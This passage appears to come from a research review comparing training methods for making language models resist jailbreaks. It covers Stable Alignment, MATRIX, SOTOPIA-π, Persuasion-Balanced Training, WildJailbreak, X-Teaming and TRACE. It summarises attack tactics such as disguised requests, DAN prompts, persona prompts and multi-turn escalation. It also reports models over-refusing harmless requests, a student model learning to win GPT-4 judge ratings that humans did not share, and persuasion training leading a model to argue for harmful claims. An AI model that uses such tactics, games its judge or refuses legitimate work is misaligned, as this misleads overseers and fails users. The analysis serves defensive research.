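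Stable Alignment scores 8.23 on the adversarial test in both the July version and the conference version, although GPT-4 judged the July results and people judged the later ones. Most of the other methods' scores changed, with RRHF's, for example, rising from 5.88 to 6.24. The matching scores could be a coincidence, but neither version discusses them. The July version also gives the full method two different scores on what appears to be the same test, 8.23 in the main results and 7.87 in the comparison of components.

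The results for ordinary supervised fine-tuning also differ between versions. In the July version, leaving it out lowered the score on ordinary questions from 7.73 to 6.15, and the researchers concluded that it was necessary. In the conference version, the score was 7.35 with or without it. The researchers say this is because the CPO loss already includes a fine-tuning term, but the July version's loss had one too. Some of these discrepancies may reflect changes in the training procedure, but they are a reason to treat small differences between the paper's scores with caution. The effect of the realignment stage on the adversarial score is more reliable, because it was large in both versions.

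An outside comparison is less favourable to Stable Alignment. Pang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation*, used it as a baseline for their own method, in which a model role-plays the consequences of its answers. GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts from each of four datasets, most of them about harmful requests. The new method won 73% to 80% of its comparisons with Stable Alignment, depending on the dataset, and 80% to 84% of those with the base model, which had no alignment training.

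Against this common opponent, Stable Alignment was only slightly better than no alignment training. This is hard to reconcile with a gain of nearly two points on HH, but the comparison is indirect. With 100 prompts per dataset, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points. Pang and colleagues started from a model with 30 billion weights, not 7 billion, and they had an interest in their own method doing well. They also didn't use jailbreaks, so their comparison doesn't directly test the HH-A result.

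The model that Liu and colleagues released differs from the original, which is a practical obstacle for anyone who wants to attack the original. According to agi-css' *Model Card for So(cially)-Good LM*, from the researchers' Hugging Face account, training began from a model already fine-tuned on Anthropic's human-preference data, not from Alpaca, and then used the first release of the Sandbox data. That release has about 42,000 examples by the paper's count, a quarter of the full 169,000. The simulated society that produced it ran partly on ChatGPT instead of GPT-4, according to Ecosyste.ms. An attack on the released model could show whether this general kind of training holds up, but it could not confirm or refute the 8.23 reported in the paper.

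## Training on role-played scenes and conversations

Stable Alignment's student learned from much larger models, so its gains may have come from those models rather than from the simulated society. Later experiments varied the source of the training data. In MATRIX, a model learns only from scenes in which it plays every part. In SOTOPIA-π, a small model learns from GPT-4's conversations, its own, or both. In Persuasion-Balanced Training, a large model learns from arguments between smaller ones.

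### One model in every role

Pang and colleagues based MATRIX on the idea that people form their values by considering everyone an action affects. The model drafts an answer to a request, then simulates what would happen if the user followed it. It invents up to four roles, which can be people or objects, and plays them all.

For example, a parent asks whether to read a teenage daughter's diary, and the draft answer is "Yes, you pay the rent." The model might cast the parent, the daughter, a family friend and the diary. The parent carries out the advice step by step, and the daughter and friend react according to their personalities. The diary has a state, such as "closed, in the drawer", which changes when someone handles it.

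The same model also acts as a modulator, which rejects actions that are impossible or contradict earlier events and decides which characters find out about each action. For example, the daughter would not know that the parent had read the diary until she found it in the wrong drawer. After each action, the modulator writes a critique of any harm that could follow. The scene ends when the characters have nothing left to do or when the parent's next step no longer makes sense. The experiments allowed at most 12 actions per scene. The modulator then summarises the consequences, and the model uses this summary to revise its draft.

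Simulating a scene for every request made a 7-billion-parameter model about 100 times slower, so Pang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its revised answers so that it could give them directly. They used 6,000 helpful and 6,000 harmful requests from Anthropic's public dataset, which Liu and colleagues also used, and added transcripts of the scenes. Most of the experiments started from Wizard-Vicuna-Uncensored, an open model without alignment training.

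No stronger model supplied answers or ratings for the training, so distillation from a better teacher cannot explain the results. Pang and colleagues believe that the model already learned about social norms in pretraining and that the scene helps it apply them. The quality of the simulation also matters. When a 7-billion-parameter model simulated the scenes for its own drafts, GPT-4 preferred the revised answers to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 41% of the time. This rose to 61% when a 30-billion-parameter model simulated the scenes for the same small model.

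### What MATRIX's judges compared

The GPT-4 comparisons of MATRIX with Stable Alignment also included other baselines. The table shows the fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model's win and loss percentages on 100 prompts per dataset; the rest were ties.

| Rival | HH | SafeRLHF | AdvBench | HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision by fixed rules | 89–5 | 81–11 | 76–6 | 90–6 |
| RLCD | 66–21 | 62–18 | 44–41 | 50–33 |
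| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65–26 | 64–30 | 74–21 | 58–33 |

RLCD trains a model on pairs of its own answers, one written under an instruction to be harmless and the other under an instruction to be harmful. It uses no role-played scenes, but it did about as well as MATRIX on AdvBench, a collection of direct harmful requests.

For the comparisons in this table, Pang and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider depth, creativity and level of detail as well as harmlessness, so a full answer could beat an equally safe short one. They repeated some of the comparisons on HH with harmlessness as the only criterion. MATRIX still beat RLCD, by 46% to 16%, but ties rose from 13% to 38%.

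The human ratings have a similar problem. Pang and colleagues gave 35 volunteers 25 questions each from a pool of 100 harmful ones, for a total of 875 ratings per model tested. For each question, the volunteers chose the better of two anonymous answers or called a tie. Overall, they preferred the 13-billion-parameter MATRIX model to GPT-4. But when asked about destroying evidence in one published example, GPT-4 declined in a single sentence, while the 30-billion-parameter MATRIX model wrote four paragraphs on the legal and environmental consequences. A volunteer could reasonably prefer the longer answer without thinking GPT-4's was harmful. The result suggests that MATRIX made refusals more informative, but it is weak evidence that the model was safer than GPT-4.

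In Pang and colleagues' detailed results, the 13-billion-weight model tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo on HarmfulQA, at 47% each, although they conclude that it won on all four datasets. It won on HH by 51% to 42%, but that difference could be due to chance.

Pang and colleagues had no access to Stable Alignment's original training code, so they compared MATRIX with their own reconstruction. They rebuilt the society of agents, using their own base model for each one, and fine-tuned on the highest-rated answers, without the contrastive loss or the training in revision. In Liu and colleagues' own tests of Stable Alignment, fine-tuning on good answers alone did far worse than the full method, so MATRIX's large lead over the reconstruction is weak evidence that it outperforms the original.

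None of the MATRIX tests used jailbreaks, even though AdvBench gets its name from earlier research on attacks. But three of the four datasets differed from the source of the training requests, so the results are some evidence that the training carried over to new sets of harmful questions.

MATRIX mainly varies feedback, one of the three ingredients in the isolation argument. The comparison with fixed rules tests whether critiques based on a scene work better than critiques based on general principles, using the same base model for both. The fixed-rule method used four rounds of criticism and revision, whereas a scene could produce up to 12 critiques, so the amount of feedback may also have mattered. Pang and colleagues found that revisions based on more than four interactions beat the original answers over 70% of the time, while those based on a single interaction won slightly more than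 half the time.

They also tested whether the model learns from the scenes themselves or only from the revised answers. Excluding ties, a model trained on the answers alone beat the base model in 85.2% of comparisons on HH, and one trained on both the answers and the transcripts beat it in 93.3%. Each version had about 90 decided comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance. Training did not include an opponent that adapted.

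### A theorem about scenes and fixed rules

Revision by fixed rules comes from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Pang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, MATRIX is at least as likely as a fixed critique to produce a harmless and helpful answer to any question. The condition is

√ξ < 1 − √(1 − e^−λ)

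Here ξ is the fixed critique's highest success rate on any question, and λ limits how unreliable the critiques from a scene can be. For long scenes, the assumption about λ implies that a typical critique, used alone, leads to a good answer with a probability of at least about e^−λ.

If this probability is 90%, the condition holds as long as the fixed critique never succeeds more than about 47% of the time. But the proof also assumes that all the critiques from a scene together work at least as well as any one of them. The scene's success rate is therefore at least about 90% by assumption, which is already higher than the fixed critique's maximum of about 47%.

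The condition is also hard to meet, because ξ covers harmless questions too. An instruction to avoid harm would rarely spoil an answer about the capital of France, so ξ should be close to 1. At ξ = 0.99, the condition allows the critiques from a scene to fail only about once in 40,000 attempts. Pang and colleagues think ξ is small because general principles give an unaligned model little guidance on a specific request. This is plausible for difficult requests, and the condition would be more realistic if the theorem covered only those.

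The proof also requires the number of interactions to grow without limit, and it assumes they are independent, although characters in a scene react to earlier events. The claim that scenes can improve on fixed rules is better supported by the direct comparisons, with GPT-4 as judge, than by the theorem.

### Learning to pursue social goals

MATRIX uses a scene to improve the answer to a single question. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SOTOPIA-π*, trained a model to take part in longer conversations. Each exercise has a scenario and two characters with private goals. In one, two friends on a road trip realise they have brought no food. One wants to find food or turn back, and the other has to persuade them to carry on. The characters can speak, gesture, act or leave.

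GPT-4 wrote 100 of these exercises for each round of training, and models acted out each one with ten different pairs of characters. GPT-4 then rated, from 0 to 10, how well each character achieved its goal. The student, Mistral 7B, learned in two ways. In behaviour cloning, it imitated highly rated conversations between two copies of GPT-4, which is a form of distillation. In self-reinforcement, it trained on the top 20% of its own conversations for each exercise.

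GPT-4 rated how well each model achieved its goals in 90 test scenarios. The original model scored 5.07. Self-reinforcement alone raised this to 5.83, and behaviour cloning alone raised it to 7.27. Behaviour cloning followed by self-reinforcement gave 7.62, the same as GPT-4's own score. The test scenarios were new, but they used the same 40 characters as the training. General knowledge fell only slightly after the combined training, from 49.2% to 48.6% on MMLU.

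To study safety, Wang and colleagues chose a single scenario. One character wants to injure a third person whom they dislike. The other shares the dislike but wants to prevent violence. Each model played each part in nine conversations, and the researchers labelled the results by hand, except for toxic words, which they counted with a word list. As the character who wants to injure someone, the models behaved as follows:

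| Model | Expressed intention to injure | Average toxic words |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 3.6 |
| With self-reinforcement | 100% | 5.5 |
| With behaviour cloning | 100% | 7.5 |
| With both | 44% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 0.3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that their method made the model safer and less toxic, but this was true only of the version that combined both kinds of training. Either kind alone left the intention to injure unchanged and increased the number of toxic words. The increase may partly reflect longer conversations, because the original model stayed engaged in only two of its nine and so had less opportunity to use such words.

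It is also unclear why the combination worked. The training rewards characters for achieving their goals, and a character who abandons a plan to injure someone fails to achieve theirs. Imitation of GPT-4 does not explain the result by itself, since the model with behaviour cloning expressed the intention to injure every time, while GPT-4 did so less than half the time. Each model was tested in nine conversations on one scenario, so a quirk of the scenario could have had a large effect.

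In the peacemaker's role, the original model persuaded the other character to give up the plan 11% of the time, compared with 89% for GPT-4. Wang and colleagues report that their best model succeeded more often than the original and suggested more alternatives to violence than GPT-4 did. This social skill is useful, but a model that is good at calming an angry character can still give a user harmful instructions.

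Human raters judged how well the models followed social rules in a wider range of situations. They used a scale from −10 to 0, where lower scores mean worse violations of moral rules or laws. On the hardest scenarios, the original model scored −1.57 and the combined version scored −0.46, a statistically significant difference. This suggests that the training improved ordinary social conduct, at least in conversations like those used in training.

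Neither result tests robustness to attack. The character with the violent goal somewhat resembles a role-play jailbreak, but nobody varied the wording or adapted it to the model. The experiment also does not isolate any of the three ingredients. It varies whether the examples come from GPT-4's conversations or the student's own, and uses feedback only to select among them. A control trained on a random sample of the student's own conversations would have shown whether the ratings helped. Every version trained on the same kinds of scenario, and no opponent adapted to the student during training.

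### A judge that overrates its pupil

GPT-4 selected the training conversations in SOTOPIA-π and also judged the finished models. To check its judgement, Wang and colleagues asked people to rate 28 conversations per model from the 14 hardest scenarios. The scores for achieving goals were:

| Model | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
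| With self-reinforcement | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| With behaviour cloning | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| With both | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

GPT-4's ratings put the best student almost level with GPT-4 itself, but human ratings put it nearly a full point behind. GPT-4's ratings of individual conversations also correlated less with human ratings for the best student (0.58) than for GPT-4 (0.86).

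Wang and colleagues attribute the widening gap to training on the judge's scores. A model trained this way can learn whatever earns high ratings, including habits that people do not value. Imitation also seems to have contributed, since the gap was twice as large after behaviour cloning as after self-reinforcement, even though both used GPT-4's ratings to select conversations. GPT-4 may overrate a model that has learned to write like it but is less capable.

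However, the sample is small. The difference between the best student and GPT-4 in the human ratings is not statistically significant (p = 0.21), so human raters may have found a smaller gap in a larger sample. The near tie in GPT-4's ratings may also be partly due to chance, since GPT-4 rated the student 5.34 and itself 5.92 on a larger set of 140 conversations from the same hard scenarios.

The same risk applies to Stable Alignment, in which ChatGPT's ratings shaped the training data, though people judged the main results of the conference version. It applies less to MATRIX, because GPT-4 judged the finished model but had no part in training it. In SOTOPIA-π, the student still improved overall in human ratings, but by less than in GPT-4's ratings.

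### Resisting and accepting persuasion

A model can also give in too easily during an argument, for example by abandoning a correct answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" Training it never to give in would solve that problem but leave it unable to accept a correction. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models both to keep correct answers when challenged and to accept corrections, using a method they call Persuasion-Balanced Training.

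Two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, argued about trivia questions. At each turn, the speaker wrote several alternative replies under different instructions. A persuader appealed to logic, to emotion or to its own expertise, while a listener either resisted or agreed. Each conversation therefore branched like a tree, with up to four turns on each branch. Every reply then received a score:

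score of a reply = (1 if its answer is correct, otherwise 0) + total score of the replies that follow it directly

A reply's score includes credit for correct answers later in the conversation, so scores are calculated from the ends of the branches backwards. Suppose one model has said that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and the other insists it is Sydney. If the first model repeats "Canberra", it earns one point. If two of the three possible next replies also say "Canberra" and the conversation ends there, the first model's reply scores 3 in total. If the first model switches to "Sydney", its reply scores 0, and the branch ends because the two models agree.

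After a short period of supervised fine-tuning, the model is trained with direct preference optimisation to prefer the higher-scoring of the two replies. When the first model starts with "Sydney" and the other argues for "Canberra", the same scoring gives a higher score to the reply that accepts "Canberra". Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained one version only on examples of resisting false claims, another only on examples of accepting correct ones, and a balanced version on equal numbers of both.

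They tested each version in three ways. In the misinformation test, an adversary argued for a false answer over several rounds. In the flip-flopping test, the researchers challenged the model's answer with "I don't think so. Are you sure?" The last test presented arguments from held-out trivia dialogues, half of which pushed the model from a right answer to a wrong one and half from a wrong answer to a right one. The results for Llama 3.1 70B, averaged over three training runs, were:

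| Measure | No extra training | Accept-only | Resist-only | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted misinformation | 60.8% | 85.8% | 15.1% | 22.7% |
| Correct before "Are you sure?" | 73.1% | 65.2% | 43.9% | 73.2% |
| Correct after "Are you sure?" | 40.1% | 55.7% | 43.5% | 73.4% |
| Correct after a false argument | 54.5% | 41.7% | 50.7% | 80.4% |
| Correct after a sound argument | 61.5% | 66.2% | 13.7% | 68.7% |

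The resist-only version adopted the least misinformation and hardly flip-flopped, but it was right less than half the time even before anyone challenged it. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that some training runs had produced a model that refused to answer questions, which resembles over-refusal. The balanced version adopted somewhat more misinformation but kept its accuracy, and it was the only one that improved on every measure in the table.

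The arguments came from models with 7 and 8 billion weights, so the 70-billion-weight student was not simply copying a stronger teacher. The benefit was less consistent for smaller students. Balanced training reduced Llama 3.1 8B's average rate of adopting misinformation from 54.4% to 38.4%, but Mistral 7B's only from 44.0% to 41.8%. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, both small models became easier to mislead. Mistral's rate rose from 31.1% to 55.2%, and Llama's from 32.8% to 44.8%.

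An analysis of when the trained Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer offers a possible explanation. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to predict its decisions from six features, including how confident each side sounded and whether the proposed answer was correct. Only the probabilities that the model gave to its original answer and to the alternative were statistically significant, and those two features alone predicted its decisions correctly 96% of the time. Balanced training therefore seems to have taught the model to choose the answer to which it gave the higher probability. This works well when that answer is the true one, but a model, especially a small one, may give a common misconception a higher probability than the truth.

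The trained model was also a better discussion partner. When an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model answered trivia questions with an 8-billion-parameter partner, the pair's accuracy was 8.7 points lower if the larger model spoke first, because the smaller model was then the first to influence the other. Balanced training of the larger model removed most of this difference. On commonsense questions, which the training had not covered, the difference shrank from 5.3 points to 0.8.

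This experiment varies the kinds of situation in the training data more cleanly than MATRIX or SOTOPIA-π does, because the method stays the same while the examples teach resistance, acceptance or both. The results show that training on both can prevent a model from learning a crude rule such as "always disagree". The experiment did not test whether the examples had to come from conversations between agents, because it had no control in which a single writer supplied the same arguments and replies. The researchers built the trees before training, so the persuaders did not adapt to the student.

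The misinformation test is adversarial but partly familiar, because its logical, emotional and expertise-based strategies come from the same earlier study as the persuader instructions used in training. The questions were new, and balanced training helped Llama 3.1 8B against all three strategies.

Persuasion can also jailbreak a model, as Franco's tests of Anthropic's models showed. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did not test harmful requests, however, and the skill may not transfer to them. In a trivia argument, a model can compare how plausible two answers are. When a user gives a respectable reason for a dangerous request, the model has to decide whether to help, and the reason may be plausible even if the user is lying.

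### Later tests of harmful influence

Two more recent studies measure how training changes harmful behaviour under other conditions. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) tests a model trained for beneficial traits with reinforcement learning. When the researchers told it to adopt a harmful medical persona, its score fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. The baseline model's score fell by 0.132 more (95% confidence interval 0.052 to 0.212), which implies a drop of about 0.25.

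The training did not make the model ignore personas in general, since a helpful medical persona raised both models' scores by nearly the same amount. This selective resistance is similar to what Persuasion-Balanced Training aims for, and it is more directly relevant to harmful behaviour than results on trivia are. But the comparison only covers models with and without the beneficial training, so it cannot show whether interaction between agents would add anything. Persona prompts are also only one kind of attack.

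Training on persuasive material may have side effects. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) describes an experiment that trained Qwen2.5 7B on examples of persuasion about harmless topics, with no malicious or deceptive arguments. The model then argued for harmful claims more often without being asked to persuade anyone. Persuasion attempts became more frequent in every topic category except controversial topics. The test counted attempts in the model's first reply and did not measure how often they would convince a person.

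SOTOPIA-π rewards characters for talking others into things, and Persuasion-Balanced Training trains on persuasive arguments. Wang and colleagues counted their model's greater persuasiveness as an improvement because it helped prevent violence in their scenario. Neither they nor Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested whether their models had also become more likely to argue for something harmful.

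## Training on recorded human attacks and multi-turn dialogues

To defend against jailbreaks more directly than by teaching a model social skills, developers can collect attempts to make it misbehave, write a good response to each and train the model on the results. Before ChatGPT, *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) had crowdworkers try to goad chatbots into offensive replies and mark each reply as safe or unsafe, then used these conversations to train a safety classifier. Researchers use newer datasets to train the chat model itself.

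### Tactics from real chat logs

In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) looked for jailbreaks in two public collections of conversations between ordinary users and chatbots. They took conversations with a single user message that a moderation tool had flagged, and kept the roughly 16,850 messages that drew a harmful response from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these messages and defined 35 tactics, then had GPT-4 label the tactics in every message and describe any new ones. Merging duplicates left 5,688 tactics, including fictional settings, disclaimers and irrelevant distractions.

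The training prompts themselves are synthetic. GPT-4 wrote about 50,000 plain harmful requests and a similar number of harmless ones that resemble them. GPT-4 and Mixtral, an open model, then disguised requests of both kinds using two to seven of the 500 most common tactics. In the bookseller example, a plain forbidden request would ask who the murderer is, and the harmless lookalike would ask who wrote the book. The disguised versions might put each question into a story about a librarian.

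The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, pairs 262,000 prompts with responses from GPT-3.5. A disguised harmful request gets the same refusal as its plain version. The model trained on it learns from single prompts that use tactics people have invented, not from conversations.

### Which examples help

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples and various parts of WildJailbreak to find out which kinds of example matter. The full mixture used 50,000 examples of each of the four kinds. The first three columns below show attack success rates, and the last shows the share of disguised harmless requests that the model refused.

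| Safety data | Plain harmful requests | New requests, familiar tactics | Outside jailbreaks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Plain requests only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised requests only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful requests only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
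| Disguised harmful requests only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |

Training on plain requests taught the model to refuse them, but most disguised requests still succeeded, as Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation predicts. When the model was trained only on disguised requests, some plain ones still succeeded.

When trained without harmless examples, the model refused more than half of the harmless disguised requests. Including harmless examples also made it more resistant to outside jailbreaks. A model can learn to refuse anything disguised if every disguised prompt in training ends in a refusal, but it has to consider the underlying request if half of those prompts deserve an answer. The amount of data probably doesn't explain the result. Outside jailbreaks succeeded 16.0% of the time after training on disguised requests only and 36.7% after training on harmful requests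 only, though each set combines two of the four kinds of examples.

The second column tests familiar tactics, because Jiang and colleagues applied the same 500 tactics to requests that were not in the training data. The outside jailbreaks come from a separate collection of human-written prompts called DAN ("do anything now"). They are a harder test, but not a clean test of new tactics, because users in the chat logs had probably tried similar prompts.

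Jiang and colleagues also trained a model on older public safety data, including DAN prompts and Anthropic's records of conversations between people and models. DAN's success rate fell from 66.0% to 27.3%, but the rate on WildJailbreak's own test fell only from 71.0% to 67.7%, and the rate for plain harmful requests rose from 59.1% to 66.0%. Training on real conversations therefore did not guarantee general protection. The researchers suspect the problem was the quality of the responses, because the older datasets record which of two answers people preferred, and a model that imitates the preferred answer learns from a bad example when both are poor.

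### Attacks spread over a conversation

In *X-Teaming*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) automated attacks that build up over several messages. One component plans the conversation, one conducts it, one scores each reply, and one rewords the attacker's message when the score drops. They ran the system against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3, starting from 10,000 plain harmful requests from WildJailbreak. Where an attack succeeded, they replaced the harmful reply with a refusal. The resulting dataset, XGuard-Train, contains 30,695 conversations with an average of about five exchanges.

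The instructions for writing these refusals cover only the last reply, so the student model learns to refuse after cooperating for several turns. Qi and colleagues' model similarly learned to switch to a refusal partway through a single response.

An earlier dataset, SafeMTData, has 1,680 dialogues. Its attacks come from a program called ActorAttack (ActorBreaker in later work), which reaches a harmful subject through innocent-looking questions about people and things connected with it.

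Each dataset helps against the attack that produced it. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on general data, with and without one of the two datasets. Adding SafeMTData reduced ActorAttack's success rate from 21.4% to 8.8%, and adding a 14,000-conversation subset of XGuard-Train reduced X-Teaming's from 79.2% to 40.9%. For Llama 3.1 8B, X-Teaming's success rate was 80.5% without either dataset. With XGuard-Train, it was 22.6% in the paper's text and 52.2% in a table, where the attacker had more attempts.

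Multi-turn training had little effect on robustness to single-turn jailbreaks. With XGuard-Train, the success rate of a set of these attacks fell from 25.8% to 23.7% against Llama and rose from 27.3% to 28.8% against Qwen. Training on SafeMTData cut Qwen's accuracy on school mathematics from 70% to 33%, while XGuard-Train reduced it only to 63%.

*LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (2024) makes the most direct comparison of single-turn and multi-turn data. It uses the same training method for both, circuit breaking, which changes a model's internal representations of harmful content. The ActorBreaker attack succeeded 28.0% of the time after training on single-turn data and 16.5% after training on multi-turn data. But ActorBreaker also generated the multi-turn data, so the advantage could come from the conversational format or from training on examples of the same attack.

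*SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, reports that methods using fixed single-turn data lost over 40% of their measured safety in multi-turn tests. Its own multi-turn method improved safety in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. But that method also uses feedback during training, so the dialogues may not explain all of the improvement.

### Attacks left out of the training data

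Many studies test models on new requests in the same format as the training data. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), for example, trains on 100 harmful requests with jailbreak versions from an automated attack, then tests on 100 other requests in the same format. This design can show that refusals extend to new subjects, but researchers have to leave whole families of attack out of the training data to find out whether refusals extend to new tactics.

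Rahman and colleagues' two datasets allow such a test, since each can be tried against the other's attack. Training on SafeMTData lowered X-Teaming's success rate against Qwen only from 79.2% to 77.4%. Training on XGuard-Train lowered ActorAttack's success rate from 44.0% to 18.9% against Llama, but only from 21.4% to 18.2% against Qwen. The researchers think SafeMTData fits models too closely to one attack, and XGuard-Train's more varied conversations may explain why its protection carried over better to the other attack on Llama.

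Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, obtained more encouraging results with SafeMTData. They fine-tuned three models on it and tested them with two multi-turn attacks that had not produced the data, RedQueen and Crescendo. They also measured over-refusal, here on a test called PHTest:

| Model | RedQueen success, before → after | Crescendo success, before → after | Harmless requests refused, before → after |
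|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 25.0% → 0.5% | 34.0% → 8.0% | 13.7% → 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% → 6.0% | 62.0% → 18.0% | 5.6% → 53.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.5% → 22.0% | 40.0% → 18.0% | 13.0% → 58.7% |

After training, all three models refused more than half of the harmless requests, so much of the apparent protection may be reluctance to answer. Lu and colleagues call the attack success rates unreliable for this reason. Their alternative method also trains on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and it separates the model's internal representations of the two. It kept RedQueen's success rate against Llama at 1.0% and Crescendo's at 10.0%, while over-refusal on PHTest was 28.7%, half the rate with ordinary fine-tuning. As with WildJailbreak, these harmless requests seem to be an important part of the data, although here the training method changed too.

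*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) uses a stricter held-out test that adds families of attack to the training data a few at a time. The defence, AlphaSteer, adjusts a Mistral 7B model's internal activity as it runs. Lower scores mean less harmful responses.

| Families in training | Evolved jailbreak texts | Altered templates | Repeated rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised strings | 35.8 | 27.1 | 38.5 |
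| + evolved jailbreak texts | 1.9 | 24.4 | 37.5 |
| + altered templates | 1.5 | 4.2 | 35.7 |
| All six families | 1.8 | 3.4 | 7.8 |

Each family's score barely changed until that family was added to the training data, then dropped sharply. Even training on three families together gave almost no protection against repeated rewriting.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports the opposite for another defence, which selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. When trained only on plain harmful requests, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average and refused 10.3% of harmless requests in an over-refusal test. Adding two families of jailbreak to the training data barely changed these figures (96.6% and 10.1%). Neither defence is ordinary fine-tuning, so the two results don't settle how far training on WildJailbreak or XGuard-Train would generalise,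 but they do show that generalisation depends on the method as well as the data.

*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) reports that standard refusal training fails to generalise to unfamiliar attacks. Its method, which is closer to ordinary fine-tuning, trains a model to reason about safety guidelines before answering. This helped, but the method still trailed the best alternatives on some of those attacks.

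### Multi-turn protection from single-turn data

*TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether defending against multi-turn attacks requires multi-turn training. It trained five models on only 400 single harmful requests, each paired with a safe response and an unsafe one. It then attacked the models with seven multi-turn methods, five of which adapted to the trained model's replies.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the safe responses barely changed the average success rate of the seven attacks against Llama 3.1 8B, which was 59.9% before training and 60.3% after. Training on the same data with TRACE, a different objective, lowered the rate to 27.1%.

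TRACE gives more weight to the words in a safe response that lead towards a refusal. It compares the original model with a copy from which researchers have removed the tendency to refuse. For the word at position j, r_j is the logarithm of its probability under the original model minus the logarithm under the copy. Each word also gets credit for what follows:

G_j = r_j + λ G_{j+1}

If a response consists of "I" with r = 0.2 and "cannot" with r = 3, and λ is 0.5, then "I" gets 0.2 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.7, although the word has little to do with refusing. When Li and colleagues set λ to zero, so that no word got credit for later words, the average success rate was 43.6%. A second part of the objective lowers the probability of the unsafe response and of likely alternatives to some of its words.

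They also give conditions under which protection can carry over from single requests to conversations. Suppose training cuts the probability of unsafe words by a factor of e^Δ on a single request, and moving the same harmful aim into a conversation changes the relevant probabilities by at most a factor of e^ε. Then some of the reduction remains in the conversation if Δ > 2ε. The resulting bound on risk falls only if training does not make the model less safe in conversations that no training request matches, and an attacker can try to steer towards those conversations.

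Over-refusal also rose, from 5.5% to 17.2% on a standard test. A milder setting lowered it to 12.2%, with an average attack success rate of 31.3%. Attacks succeeded 59.3% of the time on average against a rival method with similar over-refusal (11.8%), so refusing more often does not explain the whole improvement. X-Teaming still succeeded 76.7% of the time against Qwen3.5 9B. Li and colleagues did not apply their objective to multi-turn data; doing so might have improved the results further.

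### Attack content or social content

Jiang and colleagues' ablations change the content of the data while keeping the base model and training method fixed. This comes closer than Stable Alignment did to isolating the effect of varied situations, one part of the isolation argument. The benefit seems to come from the attacks and their harmless lookalikes, not from anything social in the data. Training on WildJailbreak protected a model even though the dataset contains no exchanges between agents, while training on plain requests without attacks left it vulnerable to most disguised requests.

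The tactics still came from people's attempts to get round chatbots' safeguards. Prompts from the chat logs used 6.3 tactics each on average, compared with 4.6 for prompts from an automated rewriting attack and 1.8 for those in Anthropic's safety data. But Jiang and colleagues did not train a copy of the model on tactics that a model had invented, so it is unclear whether the tactics need to come from people.

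A fair comparison would need four otherwise similar training sets: single requests with and without attacks, and conversations with and without attacks. Suitable conversations without attacks already exist in ProsocialDialog, which teaches chatbots to answer problematic remarks by appealing to some 160,000 social rules of thumb (*Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*, 2025). Ordinary multi-turn conversations could serve as a further control, to separate the effect of social norms from that of practice in conversation. *TurnWise* (2026) found that such data improved multi-turn ability even when they made up less than 5% of the examples in preference training. The test should use families of attack absent from all the training sets, together with harmless prompts that resemble attacks. If ProsocialDialog reduced attack success more than ordinary conversations did, without making the model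 refuse more harmless prompts, that would be evidence for a specifically social benefit.

None of these datasets includes an attacker that responds to the model being trained. X-Teaming's attacker adapted to GPT-4o and two other models when it produced XGuard-Train, but the model trained on that dataset saw only the recorded dialogues. *MTSA* (2025) makes a related criticism, that earlier automated attacks are too inflexible for complex dialogues. When X-Teaming attacked the trained Qwen model directly and could adjust to its replies, it still succeeded on two requests in five. Some later methods start from WildJailbreak's prompts but let an attacker keep rewriting them as the defender learns.

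## Training several models together, as opponents or partners

A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful as a model learns to resist them. Several research groups have therefore trained an attacker alongside the model, so that the attacks change as the model improves. Another group replaced the attacker with a partner that suggests corrections.

### One model on both sides

Self-RedTeam, by Liu, Jiang and colleagues, uses a single model as both attacker and defender. Each round starts with a seed prompt, a plain request from WildJailbreak that may be harmful or harmless. The model first rewrites the seed as the attacker, making it more deceptive while keeping its purpose, and then answers the rewritten prompt as the defender. It reasons in writing before each move, and neither role has access to the other's reasoning.

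A judge then labels the exchange. Liu, Jiang and colleagues used WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion weights, which decides whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender's reward has one part for harm and another for refusing appropriately. If each part is worth one point, the scores are:

| Prompt | Defender's reply | Harm | Refusal | Total |
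|---|---|---|---|---|
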